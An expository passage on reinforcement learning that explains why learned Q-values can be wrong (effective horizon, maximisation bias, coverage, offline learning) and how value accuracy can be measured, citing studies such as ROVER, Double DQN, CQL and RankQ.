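Real games can be closer to the second example. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved it in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps. Across BRIDGE, the number of steps calculated from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. The PPO and DQN numbers had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the worlds.

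The effective horizon leaves out generalisation, an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states. GORP learns only a fixed list of actions, and that list works only if the same actions always lead to the same states.

In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added chance to the BRIDGE worlds by giving the agent's previous action a 25% probability of repeating at each step. In more than half of the worlds, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved a return at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the optimal one. The deterministic study required exact optimality, which is a stricter test, so the two shares are not directly comparable. Many more worlds met the 95% threshold when the values first received up to four Bellman updates.

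The SQIRL algorithm still explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict returns instead of averaging them over repeated visits to the same state. It then applies a few approximate Bellman updates. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the worlds where PPO and DQN both did, and in none of the worlds where both failed. It also failed in some worlds where PPO or DQN succeeded, so random-policy values with a little lookahead don't account for everything PPO and DQN can do.

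### A theorem for all-or-nothing rewards

BRIDGE gives a count of worlds where random-policy values are good enough to pick the best actions. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that they always are for one class of problems. Its example is a language model solving a mathematics problem. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The possible texts form a tree, because each text has only one predecessor. At the end, a checker gives a fixed reward R for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

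The theorem states that, in a deterministic tree of limited depth with this kind of reward, acting greedily on the exact Q-values of the uniformly random policy is optimal. Call an action live if a correct answer is still reachable after it, and dead otherwise. The proof is then short:

1. The random policy's value for an action is R times the probability that random choices after it lead to a correct answer. Every continuation has some probability, so live actions have positive values and dead actions have a value of exactly 0.
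2. If a correct answer is reachable from the current state, at least one action is live. The action with the highest value is therefore live too.
3. After that action, a correct answer is still reachable, and the same argument applies to the next state. The agent never takes a dead action, so it finishes with a correct answer and a return of R.

If no correct answer is reachable at all, every policy gets 0 and all of them are optimal.

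The proof works for trees and also when several paths lead to the same state, as long as episodes have a limited length and the values account for the remaining steps. In a small test, He and colleagues added connections between branches, and the method still succeeded every time.

The values can be far from Q*. In another of their examples, an agent writes three letters, each chosen from A, B, C and D, and only ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA earn a reward of 1. Every first letter can begin a winning string, so each is worth 1 under Q*, but only 1/16 under the random policy. After an A, the random policy's value for C is 1/4, and only the final letter, D, has its optimal value of 1. Ranking actions that can still lead to the reward above those that can't is enough here, because all the actions that can are equally good under Q*.

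### Where the theorem stops

The result fails if rewards can take intermediate values. Suppose an agent chooses between two branches and then between two leaves:

| Branch | Rewards at its leaves | Random policy's value | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| right | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent goes right and gets 0.6, although it could have had 1. The loss can be much larger. If the left branch had one leaf worth 1 and 99 worth 0, and every leaf on the right were worth 0.02, the agent would still go right. In both cases one Bellman update fixes the problem, because the update values each branch by its best leaf.

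Whether the random policy's values are wrong here depends on the agent's purpose. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies systems meant to produce many different objects, each with a probability proportional to its reward. Such a system should choose the two branches in the table in the ratio 1 to 1.2, because the rewards at their leaves total 1 and 1.2. The random policy's values, 0.5 and 0.6, have the same ratio.

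Chance causes the same failure even with all-or-nothing rewards. Suppose the left branch offers a choice between certain success and certain failure, while the right branch gives a 60% chance of success whatever the agent does next. The random policy's values are again 0.5 and 0.6, so the agent goes right and gives up a certain success. He, Ye and colleagues tested their method on a version of the three-letter world in which a quarter of the moves did not go as intended, and the correct letters still had the highest values. That test was easy because, after the first letter, only one choice at each step can lead to a reward, and there is no safe but worse alternative.

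This problem arises in practice when a model uses tools such as search engines. In the first version of their paper, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the theorem's assumptions might not strictly hold in this case. In the 2026 version, they argue that the assumptions do hold, because a search result becomes a fixed part of the text once it arrives. The result does become fixed, but the model has to decide whether to search before it has the result. This is the same kind of choice as in the 60% example, and the proof doesn't cover it.

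The 2026 version also extends the theorem to rewards given along the way, under two conditions. First, every live action must earn a higher immediate reward than every dead one in the same state. Second, every continuation of a live action must earn more in total than every continuation of a dead one. The second condition is very demanding because it must hold even when the live action's continuation ends in a wrong answer. If both conditions hold, the greedy agent always reaches a correct answer.

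### From the theorem to a language model

The theorem assumes exact values, which nobody can calculate for a language model. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from and only one ten-token answer is correct, random choices produce that answer on average once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. This is the billion-episode example on a far larger scale. The correct first token has a higher value than the others, but no feasible amount of random sampling would reveal the difference.

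Starting from a trained model helps because it finds correct answers much more often. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) cites a bound on the effective horizon for problems with a goal:

H ≤ 1 + log_A( log(2T) / p )

Here p is a lower limit on the probability that the starting policy reaches the goal after a given action. A larger p makes the effective horizon shorter.

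The practical algorithm, ROVER, therefore samples answers from the language model rather than from a uniformly random policy. It computes Q-values from the language model's own probabilities, without a separate value network. A token's Q-value is a constant ρ times the change in the token's log-probability since the start of the current training round. All Q-values are thus 0 at the start of each round and can become negative, whereas the values in the theorem are probabilities of success multiplied by R. ROVER also subtracts the average reward of a problem's sampled answers from each answer's reward, and applies the result to every token in the answer instead of only the last.

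ROVER trains each token's Q-value towards the adjusted reward plus the average Q-value of all possible next tokens, whereas Q-learning would use the highest. This average is the only part of the theorem that ROVER keeps. Removing it made the model's answers shorter and less varied, and sharply reduced its chance of solving a problem within several attempts. He, Ye and colleagues also show that, without the average, ROVER's updates are nearly the same as those of GRPO, a standard training method, provided the updates are small and GRPO omits one of its scaling steps.

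ROVER also departs from greedy choice, so that the model will find several ways of solving a problem. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/ρ), and the paper proves that the expected loss disappears as ρ approaches 0. The experiments mostly use ρ = 1, where the guarantee is weak. With ρ = 1 and exact values in the three-letter world, this rule picks the right second letter 30% of the time and the right third letter 48% of the time, for a success rate of about 14%. The paper reports 100% for that world at ρ = 1, so the test presumably used a different rule or different values.

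The gains in mathematics were nonetheless large for one model. He, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. It solved an average of 22.6% of problems on the first attempt when trained with ROVER, compared with 14.4% with the best of three standard methods. With 256 attempts per problem, the figures were 72.0% and 55.2%. The gain was much smaller for a model half the size, whose average first-attempt score over seven benchmarks was 36.5% with ROVER and 35.3% with GRPO. These results support ROVER as a training method, but they don't test the theorem, because neither the sampled answers nor the learned Q-values come from a uniformly random policy.

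## Why does training leave some values wrong?

Real training never fully meets the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's proof, so Q-learning can stop well short of Q*.

### Actions the agent rarely tries

Coverage is how well the training data include the relevant states and actions. A successful agent produces data with very uneven coverage. Suppose an agent in the four-state world already ranks every action correctly and chooses at random 10% of the time. Half of its random choices are the greedy action, so it takes a different action on only 5% of steps. It moves forward from A in 95 of every 100 episodes, but it visits D only about 16 times per 100 episodes and drops into the pit about once in 127 episodes.

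With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 35% of the initial error is left after ten updates. Forward in A is updated ten times in about 11 episodes, but drop takes about 1,270. The imbalance is far worse in larger worlds. If the agent can reach a state only by making five unusual moves in a row, it gets there about three times in ten million attempts.

### Errors that spread backwards

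An action's estimated value can stay wrong even if the agent tries the action often, because bootstrapping computes the target for each update from other estimates. In the learned table, the highest estimate in D is 2, but the best action there is worth 7. If the agent goes sideways from A to D with a step size of 1, its new estimate for side is −1 + 2 = 1. This is 5 too low, even though the agent observed the reward and the next state correctly. Repeating the update doesn't help until the estimates in D improve.

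Discounting shrinks an error only slowly as it propagates back to earlier states. At γ = 0.99, an error can still be 37% of its original size after propagating back 100 steps.

The Q-learning target uses only the highest action estimate in the next state, so an error in any other action's estimate changes the target only if it makes that estimate the highest. Suppose the estimate for *return* in D is correct, at 7. Lowering the estimate for *drop* from −11 to −100 leaves the target for *side* unchanged, because *return* still has the highest estimate. Raising the estimate for *drop* to 12 increases the target by 5.

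### Why the maximum pushes values up

Because of this asymmetry, estimates that are right on average can still produce targets that are too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this maximisation bias in a simple case. All n actions in a state have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent random error, with every size between −ε and ε equally likely. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of

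ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is because the n errors are like random points on a line of length 2ε. They divide the line into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, 2ε/(n + 1), so the highest point is on average one gap below the top. The bias is a third of ε with two actions and two thirds of ε with five. The Q-learning target multiplies this bias by γ.

If one action is better than the others by more than 2ε, the errors can't change which estimate is highest, and the bias disappears. A large action gap therefore protects both the ranking of actions and the accuracy of the targets.

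This bias matters more in long tasks. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a distant goal, states far from the goal have nearly equal values, and a small overestimate can put them in the wrong order. For a path of 60 moves with five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that ε has to be below 0.00943, even with the most favourable discount factor γ. This assumes the worst case, in which the later values are exact and the bias is as large as it can be. They also trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle. With their best method, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. One of their weaker networks often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

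Errors from any source, whether chance, too little data or a poorly fitting network, can make the highest value estimate too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if m actions have the same true value, and their estimates average to that value but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For example, if two actions are both worth 7 and their estimates are 6 and 8, C is 1 and the highest estimate is 1 too high.

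Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in *Double Q-learning* (2010), reduces the bias by learning two sets of estimates from different experience. To update the first set, Q₁, the agent uses Q₁ to choose the best next action a* and Q₂ to value it:

target = r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*)

If a* ranks first in Q₁ only because of a lucky error, Q₂ probably doesn't contain the same error. The drawback is that the estimates can be too low instead. Suppose two actions are worth 7 and 6, and the worse one ranks first in Q₁ 20% of the time. If Q₂ is right on average, it gives a mean value of 6.8, although the best action is worth 7. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) adds that in Thrun and Schwartz's model the method has several approximate fixed points, which are sets of values where learning nearly stops.

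Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the values DQN learned on six Atari games with the returns its final policy collected. The values were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began. The team's replacement for DQN, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the same network to estimate the chosen action's value. It brought the values closer to the returns and raised scores on several games.

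An older copy of the network still shares many of the current network's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates, as in the original double Q-learning, but let them share most of one network. This reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved performance in 47, and raised the overall score 31% above Double DQN's. Using two separate networks reduced overestimation further, often turning it into underestimation, but the overall gain was only 23%, so more accurate values don't always come with better play.

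Both studies compared value estimates with returns from the agents' own episodes. They therefore checked the estimates only for actions the agents took, and the estimates for other actions could have been much further off.

### Overestimates get tested

An agent that gathers its own data tends to find out when it has overestimated an action, because it goes and tries it. Suppose we change the estimate for drop in the learned table from 2 to 12 and use a step size of 1. In the first episode, a random choice takes the agent sideways from A. After that it always acts greedily:

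| | Side in A | Return in D | Drop in D | Route | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 | 12 | | |
| After episode 1 | 11 | 1 | −11 | A, D, pit | −12 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 7 | −11 | A, D, B, C, goal | 6 |
| After episode 3 | 0 | 7 | −11 | A, B, C, goal | 7 |

The move to D raises the estimate for *side* in A to −1 + 12 = 11. The agent then drops into the pit and learns that *drop* is worth −11. *Side* still looks better than *forward* in A, so the agent goes to D again in the second episode. The best estimate in D is now 1, so the estimate for *side* falls to −1 + 1 = 0. The agent takes *return*, learns that its true value is 7, and continues to the goal.

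Both estimates in D are now correct, but the estimate for side in A is still 0 instead of 6. Because forward looks better, the agent would try side again only if it chose at random or its estimate for forward fell.

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls it corrective feedback when an agent tries the actions it overrates and learns their true values. If this process worked perfectly, the remaining errors among easily reached actions would mostly be underestimates, as in the three side entries of the learned table. But maximisation bias and generalisation tend to produce overestimates, so we can't assume the same pattern in a trained network.

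An agent trained on fixed data cannot correct a value by trying the action. Suppose the recordings contain the usual route and one sideways move from A to D, but no moves from D. The value of drop again starts at 12. Every pass through the data sets the value of side in A to 11, and nothing in the data changes the 12. After training, the agent goes straight to D and drops into the pit. Training longer on the same data would not help, although a single real attempt at drop would have exposed the error.

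### When trying an action isn't enough

When an episode lasts one step, the agent can correct its estimate of an action's value by trying the action and observing the reward. With bootstrapping, that estimate also depends on the agent's estimates for later states, so an error may come from a later state that the agent seldom visits.

Kumar and colleagues use a tree of seven states to show how training can leave some values wrong. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right until it reaches one of four leaves. It updates the root in every episode, but each episode reaches only one leaf. The root's value therefore depends on estimates that the agent updates much less often. If the agent stored each value separately in a table, this would only slow learning. In their example, however, some states share parameters, so a bad update near the root can spoil estimates that were correct elsewhere.

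Learning can be provably and extremely slow, even when the agent has data on every transition and its approximator can represent Q* almost perfectly. In one family of worlds with 2ᴴ states, the number of rounds of updates needed grows at least in proportion to γ⁻ᴴ, if learning converges at all. At γ = 0.5, adding 1 to H doubles that lower bound.

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues also trained neural networks on small worlds where they could calculate Q*. They supplied every transition and weighted the transitions to imitate the data that an agent would collect. They measured the error in the Q-values, weighted by how often the current policy visited each state and action. In some runs the error levelled off well above zero. In others it rose sharply, even after the policy had come close to the best possible return. For long periods in one run, errors tended to grow in the states that the policy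 visited most, so an agent's estimates can be inaccurate even on its usual path.

Their remedy, DisCor, gives less weight to updates with unreliable targets. A second network estimates the accumulated error Δ of each Q-value. The weight of an update is proportional to

exp( −γΔ(s′, a′)/τ )

Here a′ is the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, and τ controls how sharply the weight falls as the error grows. On a benchmark of ten robot tasks learned together, an actor-critic method called SAC made progress on three tasks after 500,000 steps, and SAC with DisCor made progress on seven. The gains on easier control tasks were small. DisCor requires training another network, which also learns by bootstrapping and can be wrong. In the small worlds, replacing this network's estimates with the true errors generally improved performance.

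### Accurate on the path, but still on the wrong path

An agent can value every state it visits correctly and still choose the worst available route. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, built a small world where this happens. From the start state, the agent goes either left through L1 and L2 or right through R1 and R2. The left route gives rewards of 0, 1 and −1, for a total of 0, and the right route gives 0, −1 and 3, for a total of 2.

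The agent stores one value per state, but L1 has to share its value with R2, and L2 with R1. Training fits the values to whichever route the agent is currently taking:

| State | True value | Estimate while going left | Estimate while going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| L2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| R1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| R2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When the agent goes right, its estimates for R1 and R2 are exact. But L1 now has the value 3 from R2, and R1 has only 2, so the agent switches to the left. Training then makes the estimates for L1 and L2 exact and gives R1 a value of −1. Since L1's value of 0 is higher, the agent stays on the left permanently. Its estimates have no error on its usual path, but it earns 0 instead of 2.

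The same failure happens when the agent learns from complete returns, so it doesn't require bootstrapping. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods on this world, and all three consistently settled on the left. In a version for neural networks, a DQN with two hidden units usually came to favour the worse route, but in 7 of 30 runs it ended with similar values for both routes and kept switching between them. With four hidden units it learned the better route, though very slowly.

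A limited network can also cause errors in Q-learning, because the learning targets may assume combinations of later choices that the network can't represent. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls this delusional bias. In the paper's example, the best plan is to choose "continue" in each of four states, for a return of 2. The approximator can't rank "continue" first in both the second and third states, so the agent can never carry out this plan. Q-learning still calculates its targets as if the agent could make each choice independently. The best policy that the approximator can represent has a return of 0.5, but Q-learning settles on one with a return of 0.3. Lu and colleagues fix this by storing several values for each action, along with the later choices that each value depends on, which requires much more bookkeeping.

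### Values for actions missing from the data

A neural network gives a value for every action, including actions that never appear in its training data. It estimates the values of unseen actions by generalising from the actions that do appear, and data from a very good agent can be a poor basis for this.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated car on a line. The car receives a reward of 100 for reaching the centre and is penalised for large movements. Its actions range from −1 to 1, and the world is small enough to calculate Q*. They trained one network on actions within 0.05 of the best one, and another on actions within 0.5 of it. Both networks learned from the true Q-values, so there was no bootstrapping or noise in the targets.

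The network with the more varied data learned Q* well. The other gave nearly the same value to every action in a state. Its data covered only a narrow group of actions with nearly equal values, and didn't show how quickly the value falls outside that group. Its estimates could therefore be accurate for the recorded actions but useless for choosing between those actions and bad ones.

The same pattern appeared in simulated robots. Kim and colleagues trained Q-functions on recordings from experts and on more varied recordings from agents that were still learning. They then trained policies to choose the highest-valued actions and compared them with Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded actions associated with high returns. An expert scores about 100:

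| Robot | Expert data, imitation | Expert data, highest Q-value | Varied data, imitation | Varied data, highest Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 91.4 | −4.1 | 36.6 | 52.8 |
| Hopper | 110.1 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 92.1 |
| Walker2d | 109.2 | −0.2 | 66.6 | 91.2 |

When critics were trained on expert data, choosing the action with the highest Q-value failed completely on all three robots. The varied data contained worse behaviour but produced much better critics. An agent that becomes very good at its task and stops exploring therefore generates poor data for learning the values of any other behaviour.

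### Two networks with the same data

The variety of the data changed along with its quality in these experiments. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) kept the data identical by training two Double DQN networks on the same batches in the same order. The active network played the game, and the passive one learned from the active network's experience. Apart from that, the networks differed only in their random starting parameters.

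The passive network generally played much worse. Across 57 Atari games, the two networks gave similar values to the actions the active network usually took, but agreed less on the others. After 100 million steps, their greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. This disagreement alone doesn't prove that either network is wrong, because many choices have little effect in some games, such as Pong, where the passive network did well. But in about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and these errors grew during training.

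Ostrovski and colleagues then ran a series of tests, mostly on four games, to separate the possible causes.

When the passive network learned from the active network's targets instead of bootstrapping from its own estimates, its overestimation disappeared, but its scores improved only slightly. Bootstrapping had therefore made the errors larger, but it was not the main reason the network played poorly.

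Coverage mattered much more, since the passive network came closer to the active one's performance when the active one took more random actions. A larger store of past experience also helped, though it mostly delayed the decline. Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse, so the cause wasn't a lack of training. The most effective change was to replace some of the passive network's data with experience from its own play. Replacing 10–20% greatly reduced the gap, and replacing half removed it. This is what we'd expect if the network needs to try the actions it overestimates, which often differ from those the other network overestimates.

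When the passive network shared all but the last layer with the active network, it played equally well. Most of its generalisation then came from layers trained by the active network. In another test, the passive network learned to copy the active network's values for every action, including untaken ones. The gap in performance shrank greatly and closed in some games, so values for untaken actions were a large part of what the passive network had been missing.

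In the forked version of the experiment, the researchers copied a network that already played well. They froze the original, kept it playing to generate data, and continued training the copy on that data. The two networks started with the same parameters and policy, but the copy's performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

They repeated this with the simplest possible learning task, predicting the complete returns that the frozen network collected, which removed both bootstrapping and the maximum. The copy's predictions on those data became accurate, but it still played very poorly when it acted greedily on its value estimates. Its values for rarely taken actions had drifted, and some had risen above the value of the right action. A greedy agent can therefore fail even when its network starts as a copy of a good agent's network and has low value error on that agent's usual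 path.

### Learning from fixed data, and what it costs

When an agent can't gather its own data, one option is to make it distrust actions that the data don't contain. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and three colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by adding a penalty to the usual training error:

α · (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the recorded actions)

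Minimising CQL's penalty lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises those of recorded actions. Suppose the only action recorded at A is "forward", but the network has given "side" a value of 9. Without the penalty, the agent would go sideways. CQL lowers the value of "side" and slightly raises the value of "forward" until "forward" ranks first.

However, if the policy still chooses side occasionally, the penalty keeps lowering side's estimated value, and the data contain no sideways moves to raise it again. The estimate can fall far below the true value of 6. Choi and Xu (2026) point out in *RankQ* that an agent that later starts gathering its own data may need many updates to correct such a low estimate. A method called Cal-QL stops pushing an estimate down once it reaches the value of a reference policy. If that policy is the one that recorded the data, Cal-QL stops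 pushing side's estimate down at 7.

Both methods favour recorded actions whether they were good or bad. In one of Choi and Xu's robot datasets, only about 64 of 800 recorded attempts succeeded, so most of the favoured actions came from failures. A penalty that is too strong can also lower the success rate, as it did in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

Choi and Xu's alternative, RankQ, trains the critic to put actions in order. It keeps the usual bootstrapped training and adds a loss for each pair of actions:

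log( 1 + exp( Q(s, worse) − Q(s, better) ) )

The loss is small when the better action has a much higher value, and large when the order is wrong. Since nobody has labelled the actions as better or worse, RankQ creates its own comparisons. In a successful attempt, the recorded action should rank first, followed by a slightly altered version, a more heavily altered version and a random action. The recorded action should also rank above an action taken from another state. In a failed attempt, the recorded action only has to rank above a random action.

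Choi and Xu used RankQ to improve a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In simulation, they gave each method 200 recorded attempts and then 800 new ones. RankQ raised the model's success rate at stacking cubes from 24% to 94%, while the best competing method reached about 30%. Across three tasks, RankQ led by an average of 38.2 percentage points.

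The advantage was smaller when the methods had more data. After training policies for much longer in simulation, the researchers tested cube stacking on a real robot, with 72 attempts for each policy. The original model succeeded 31 times, Cal-QL 61 times, an early version of RankQ 64 times and the fully trained RankQ policy 61 times. The fully trained RankQ policy had learned to save time by dropping the cube from a height, which worked in the simulator but made real cubes bounce.

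RankQ also needs fewer value calculations than CQL and Cal-QL, which took about 60% longer to train in the larger simulated experiment. But it requires a record of which attempts succeeded, and it assumes that actions close to a successful one are usually better than distant ones. That assumption can fail when two very different actions both work, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, but the action halfway between them leads to a collision.

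RankQ's critic was the most accurate at ranking successful actions above the four kinds of artificial alternatives, partly because Choi and Xu trained it on those same comparisons. The test doesn't measure how close the critic's values are to the true ones, or whether it correctly ranks two actions when neither appears in the data.

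## How can value accuracy be measured apart from task success?

We measure task success by running the agent and counting the episodes it completes. To measure value accuracy, we have to choose which true values to compare the estimates with, which states and actions to test, and which error measure to use. The learned table from the four-state world can look perfectly accurate or badly wrong depending on these choices.

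### Finding the true values

The true values can be Q* or the Q-values of the agent's own policy. This choice changes the sign of the learned table's average error. Its eight estimates average 1.4 below Q* but 5.4 above the Q-values of the agent's own policy.

In a small world, dynamic programming methods such as value iteration can compute either set of values almost exactly. Jueng ran value iteration on the five-by-five grid to a tolerance of 10⁻¹², so errors in the reference values were far too small to affect the comparison.

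Exact answers also help researchers find where errors come from. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used them to study, one at a time, errors from the network, from limited samples and from changing targets. They called this "unit testing", a term from programming.

Dynamic programming needs a full list of states and transitions. If we have only a simulator that can return to a saved state, we can make a Monte Carlo estimate by starting every run from the same state with the action being tested. The average return also gives a lower bound on Q*, because no policy can do better than Q*. If runs that start with the action "return" in state D average 7, the learned estimate of 1 is at least 6 below Q*. Runs that start with "side" in state A average −12 under the agent's own policy, which shows only that Q* is at least −12.

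We also have to decide whether the agent keeps exploring during the test. Suppose an agent ranks every action in the four-state world correctly but chooses at random 10% of the time. After moving forward from A, it gets 6.6 on average, so a correct Q* estimate of 7 would look 0.4 too high.

If the policy or the environment involves chance, the average return has a sampling error, whose typical size is the standard deviation of the returns divided by the square root of the number of runs. Suppose again that forward from A leads to D 10% of the time. The agent with the learned table then gets 7 in 90% of episodes and −12 in the rest, with a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 5.7. The sampling error is about 0.57 after 100 runs, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 3,250 runs. If we compare a perfect estimate of 5.1 with individual returns instead of their average, the mean squared error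 is about 32.5, all of it due to chance.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes an engine-replacement example that shows how many samples a comparison can need. The survey estimated one Q-learning target from a million random draws, with an average error of 0.0004. In the same example, the largest error in a Q-learning table still averaged 0.0312 after 40,000 rounds of updates. With only 100 draws, the sampling error would be about 0.04, larger than the learning error.

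Comparing two actions takes fewer runs if both are tested with the same random events. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) copies a simulator state once for each possible first action, then uses the same random events and the same later actions in every copy. Suppose a coin toss added 10 to each return in the four-state world or subtracted 10 from it, whatever the agent did. Measuring the gap of 1 between forward and side in A to within about 0.1 would take 20,000 pairs of runs with separate tosses, but a single pair with a shared toss gives exactly 1.

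The runs lasted only 12 steps, and the later actions were random, so the test identified the best first action for an agent that then acts at random. The paper warns that the test measures neither the return on the simulator's standard tasks nor long-term success.

The measured return must also use the same discounting and the same rewards as the estimates. An agent that earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps has an undiscounted score of 1,000, but with γ = 0.99 the correct value estimate at the start is about 100. Comparing the two would make a perfect critic look about 900 too low. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) checks its critics against discounted returns and reports performance separately as undiscounted returns. Some Atari agents train on rewards capped at 1, so their estimates can't be checked against the game score either.

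### Choosing the states and actions

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the possible states into three groups:

- On-policy states are those the agent reaches with more than some small probability when it follows its policy from its normal start. They make up its usual path.
- Off-policy states are those that another policy could reach from the same start, but this agent doesn't.
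- Unreachable states are those that no policy can reach from that start, although the rules of the environment still determine what would happen there.

In the four-state world, A, B and C are on-policy and D is off-policy. None of the four is unreachable, but we could add an unreachable state E, from which forward leads to C. No move would lead to E, so the agent could be there only if we placed it there.

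For an agent to do well in a group of states, Witty and colleagues require its estimates to be close to the values of its own policy, and those values to be close to optimal. An agent can meet either condition without the other. Suppose its estimates in D were −20 for returning and −11 for dropping into the pit. It would drop and get the −11 it predicted, which is 18 less than the best action would give. If its estimates were instead Q* plus 50, it would always choose the best action, but every prediction would be 50 too high.

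For on-policy states, the definition compares only each state's value, which depends on the action the agent takes there. The learned table passes this test perfectly because the test never uses the estimates for the untaken action, side. A complete test should also cover untaken actions on the usual path. With a resettable simulator, we can restore a state on that path, force the agent to take the other action once, and then let it continue normally.

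Witty and colleagues tested agents on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in lines on a grid while avoiding enemies. They produced off-policy states in three ways. In the first, the agent played for 100 to 900 steps and then took 10 or 20 random actions. This is easy to do on a large scale, but random actions can end the episode or leave the agent on its usual path. For example, two random actions from A are equally likely to lead to B, C, D or the pit, so only a quarter of these attempts would test an off-policy state.

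In the second, the agent took over partway through a game played by another trained agent. The two agents' usual paths may overlap, especially if their training was similar, so the researchers chose agents that differed in their networks or in how much they explored. In the third, the agent took over from states that four people had reached in 30 games each. People may reach unusual states because they play for fun or novelty instead of reward.

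Researchers created unreachable states by building an editable version of Amidar. Before a game began, they removed enemies, moved an enemy along its track, added a line, filled in some lines or changed the player's starting position. Making one kind of change at a time helps to show what causes a failure, whereas an off-policy state, taken from another player's game, may differ in many ways at once. Unreachable states also can't have appeared in training, while an outside evaluator often can't check whether an off-policy state did. The agents overestimated the values of both kinds of state.

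A low return from a test state doesn't prove that the agent acted badly, because the state itself may be bad. A return of −11 from D is poor because 7 was possible, but if drop were the only action there, −11 would be the best return. The optimal values for Amidar were unknown, so the researchers trained another agent on each kind of edited game to see how much reward an agent could earn.

### Choosing an error measure

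For each state and action tested, let e be the estimate minus the true value. The mean squared error is the average of e². The average bias is the average of e, and it shows whether the estimates are generally too high or too low. The spread of the bias is the standard deviation of e. The three are related:

mean squared error = (average bias)² + (spread of the bias)²

Other measures concern the agent's choices. We can count the states in which the greedy action is optimal, or calculate the value lost by taking the greedy action once, V*(s) − Q*(s, a). Here are the results, measured against Q*, for the learned table and for a second table that adds 50 to every entry of Q*:

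| Measure | Learned table, usual path | Learned table, all states and actions | Q* plus 50, all states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0 | 39.1 | 2,500 |
| Average bias | 0 | −1.4 | 50 |
| Spread of the bias | 0 | 6.1 | 0 |
| States where the greedy action is optimal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average value lost per state | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

The first column counts only the actions that the agent takes. Both agents reach the goal from A every time. The second table has 64 times the mean squared error of the first, but its greedy action is optimal in every state.

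The 39.1 figure weights all eight entries equally. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) defines mean squared error as an average over the data, so frequent actions count more. Suppose the data come from an agent that ranks every action correctly but chooses at random 10% of the time. The learned table's mean squared error on those data is only 3.7, because they contain few visits to D.

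In 2021, Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the bias in value estimates by running the current policy and comparing the estimate at each step with the discounted return that followed. They argue that the spread of the bias matters as much as its average, since a uniform bias doesn't change which action ranks highest. Their method, REDQ, trains ten Q-networks and calculates each target from the lower of two randomly chosen networks' estimates. On a simulated four-legged robot, REDQ's estimates were slightly too low by a nearly constant amount, and it learned faster than two other methods whose bias varied more.

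They also divided each bias by the size of the average return, because returns change greatly during training. This makes early and late results easier to compare, but the ratio becomes meaningless if the average return is close to zero.

The measured spread in error is only a rough guide to whether the agent will choose well. It covers only actions the agent took, and the learned table has no spread on those actions. A large spread between states can also be harmless, because only differences in error between actions in the same state can change the agent's choice.

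When several actions are equally good, a test should accept any of them. Jueng counted a greedy action as correct if it belonged to the set of optimal actions:

A*(s) = { a : r + γV*(s′) = V*(s) }

If the goal is two cells to the right and two cells down, for example, moving right and moving down can be equally good, so comparing the agent with a single preferred route would count some optimal choices as mistakes. Jueng also reported the largest error in state values, but this measure uses only the highest estimate in each state. In the learned table, the largest state-value error is 5, for state D, even though the estimate for drop is off by 13.

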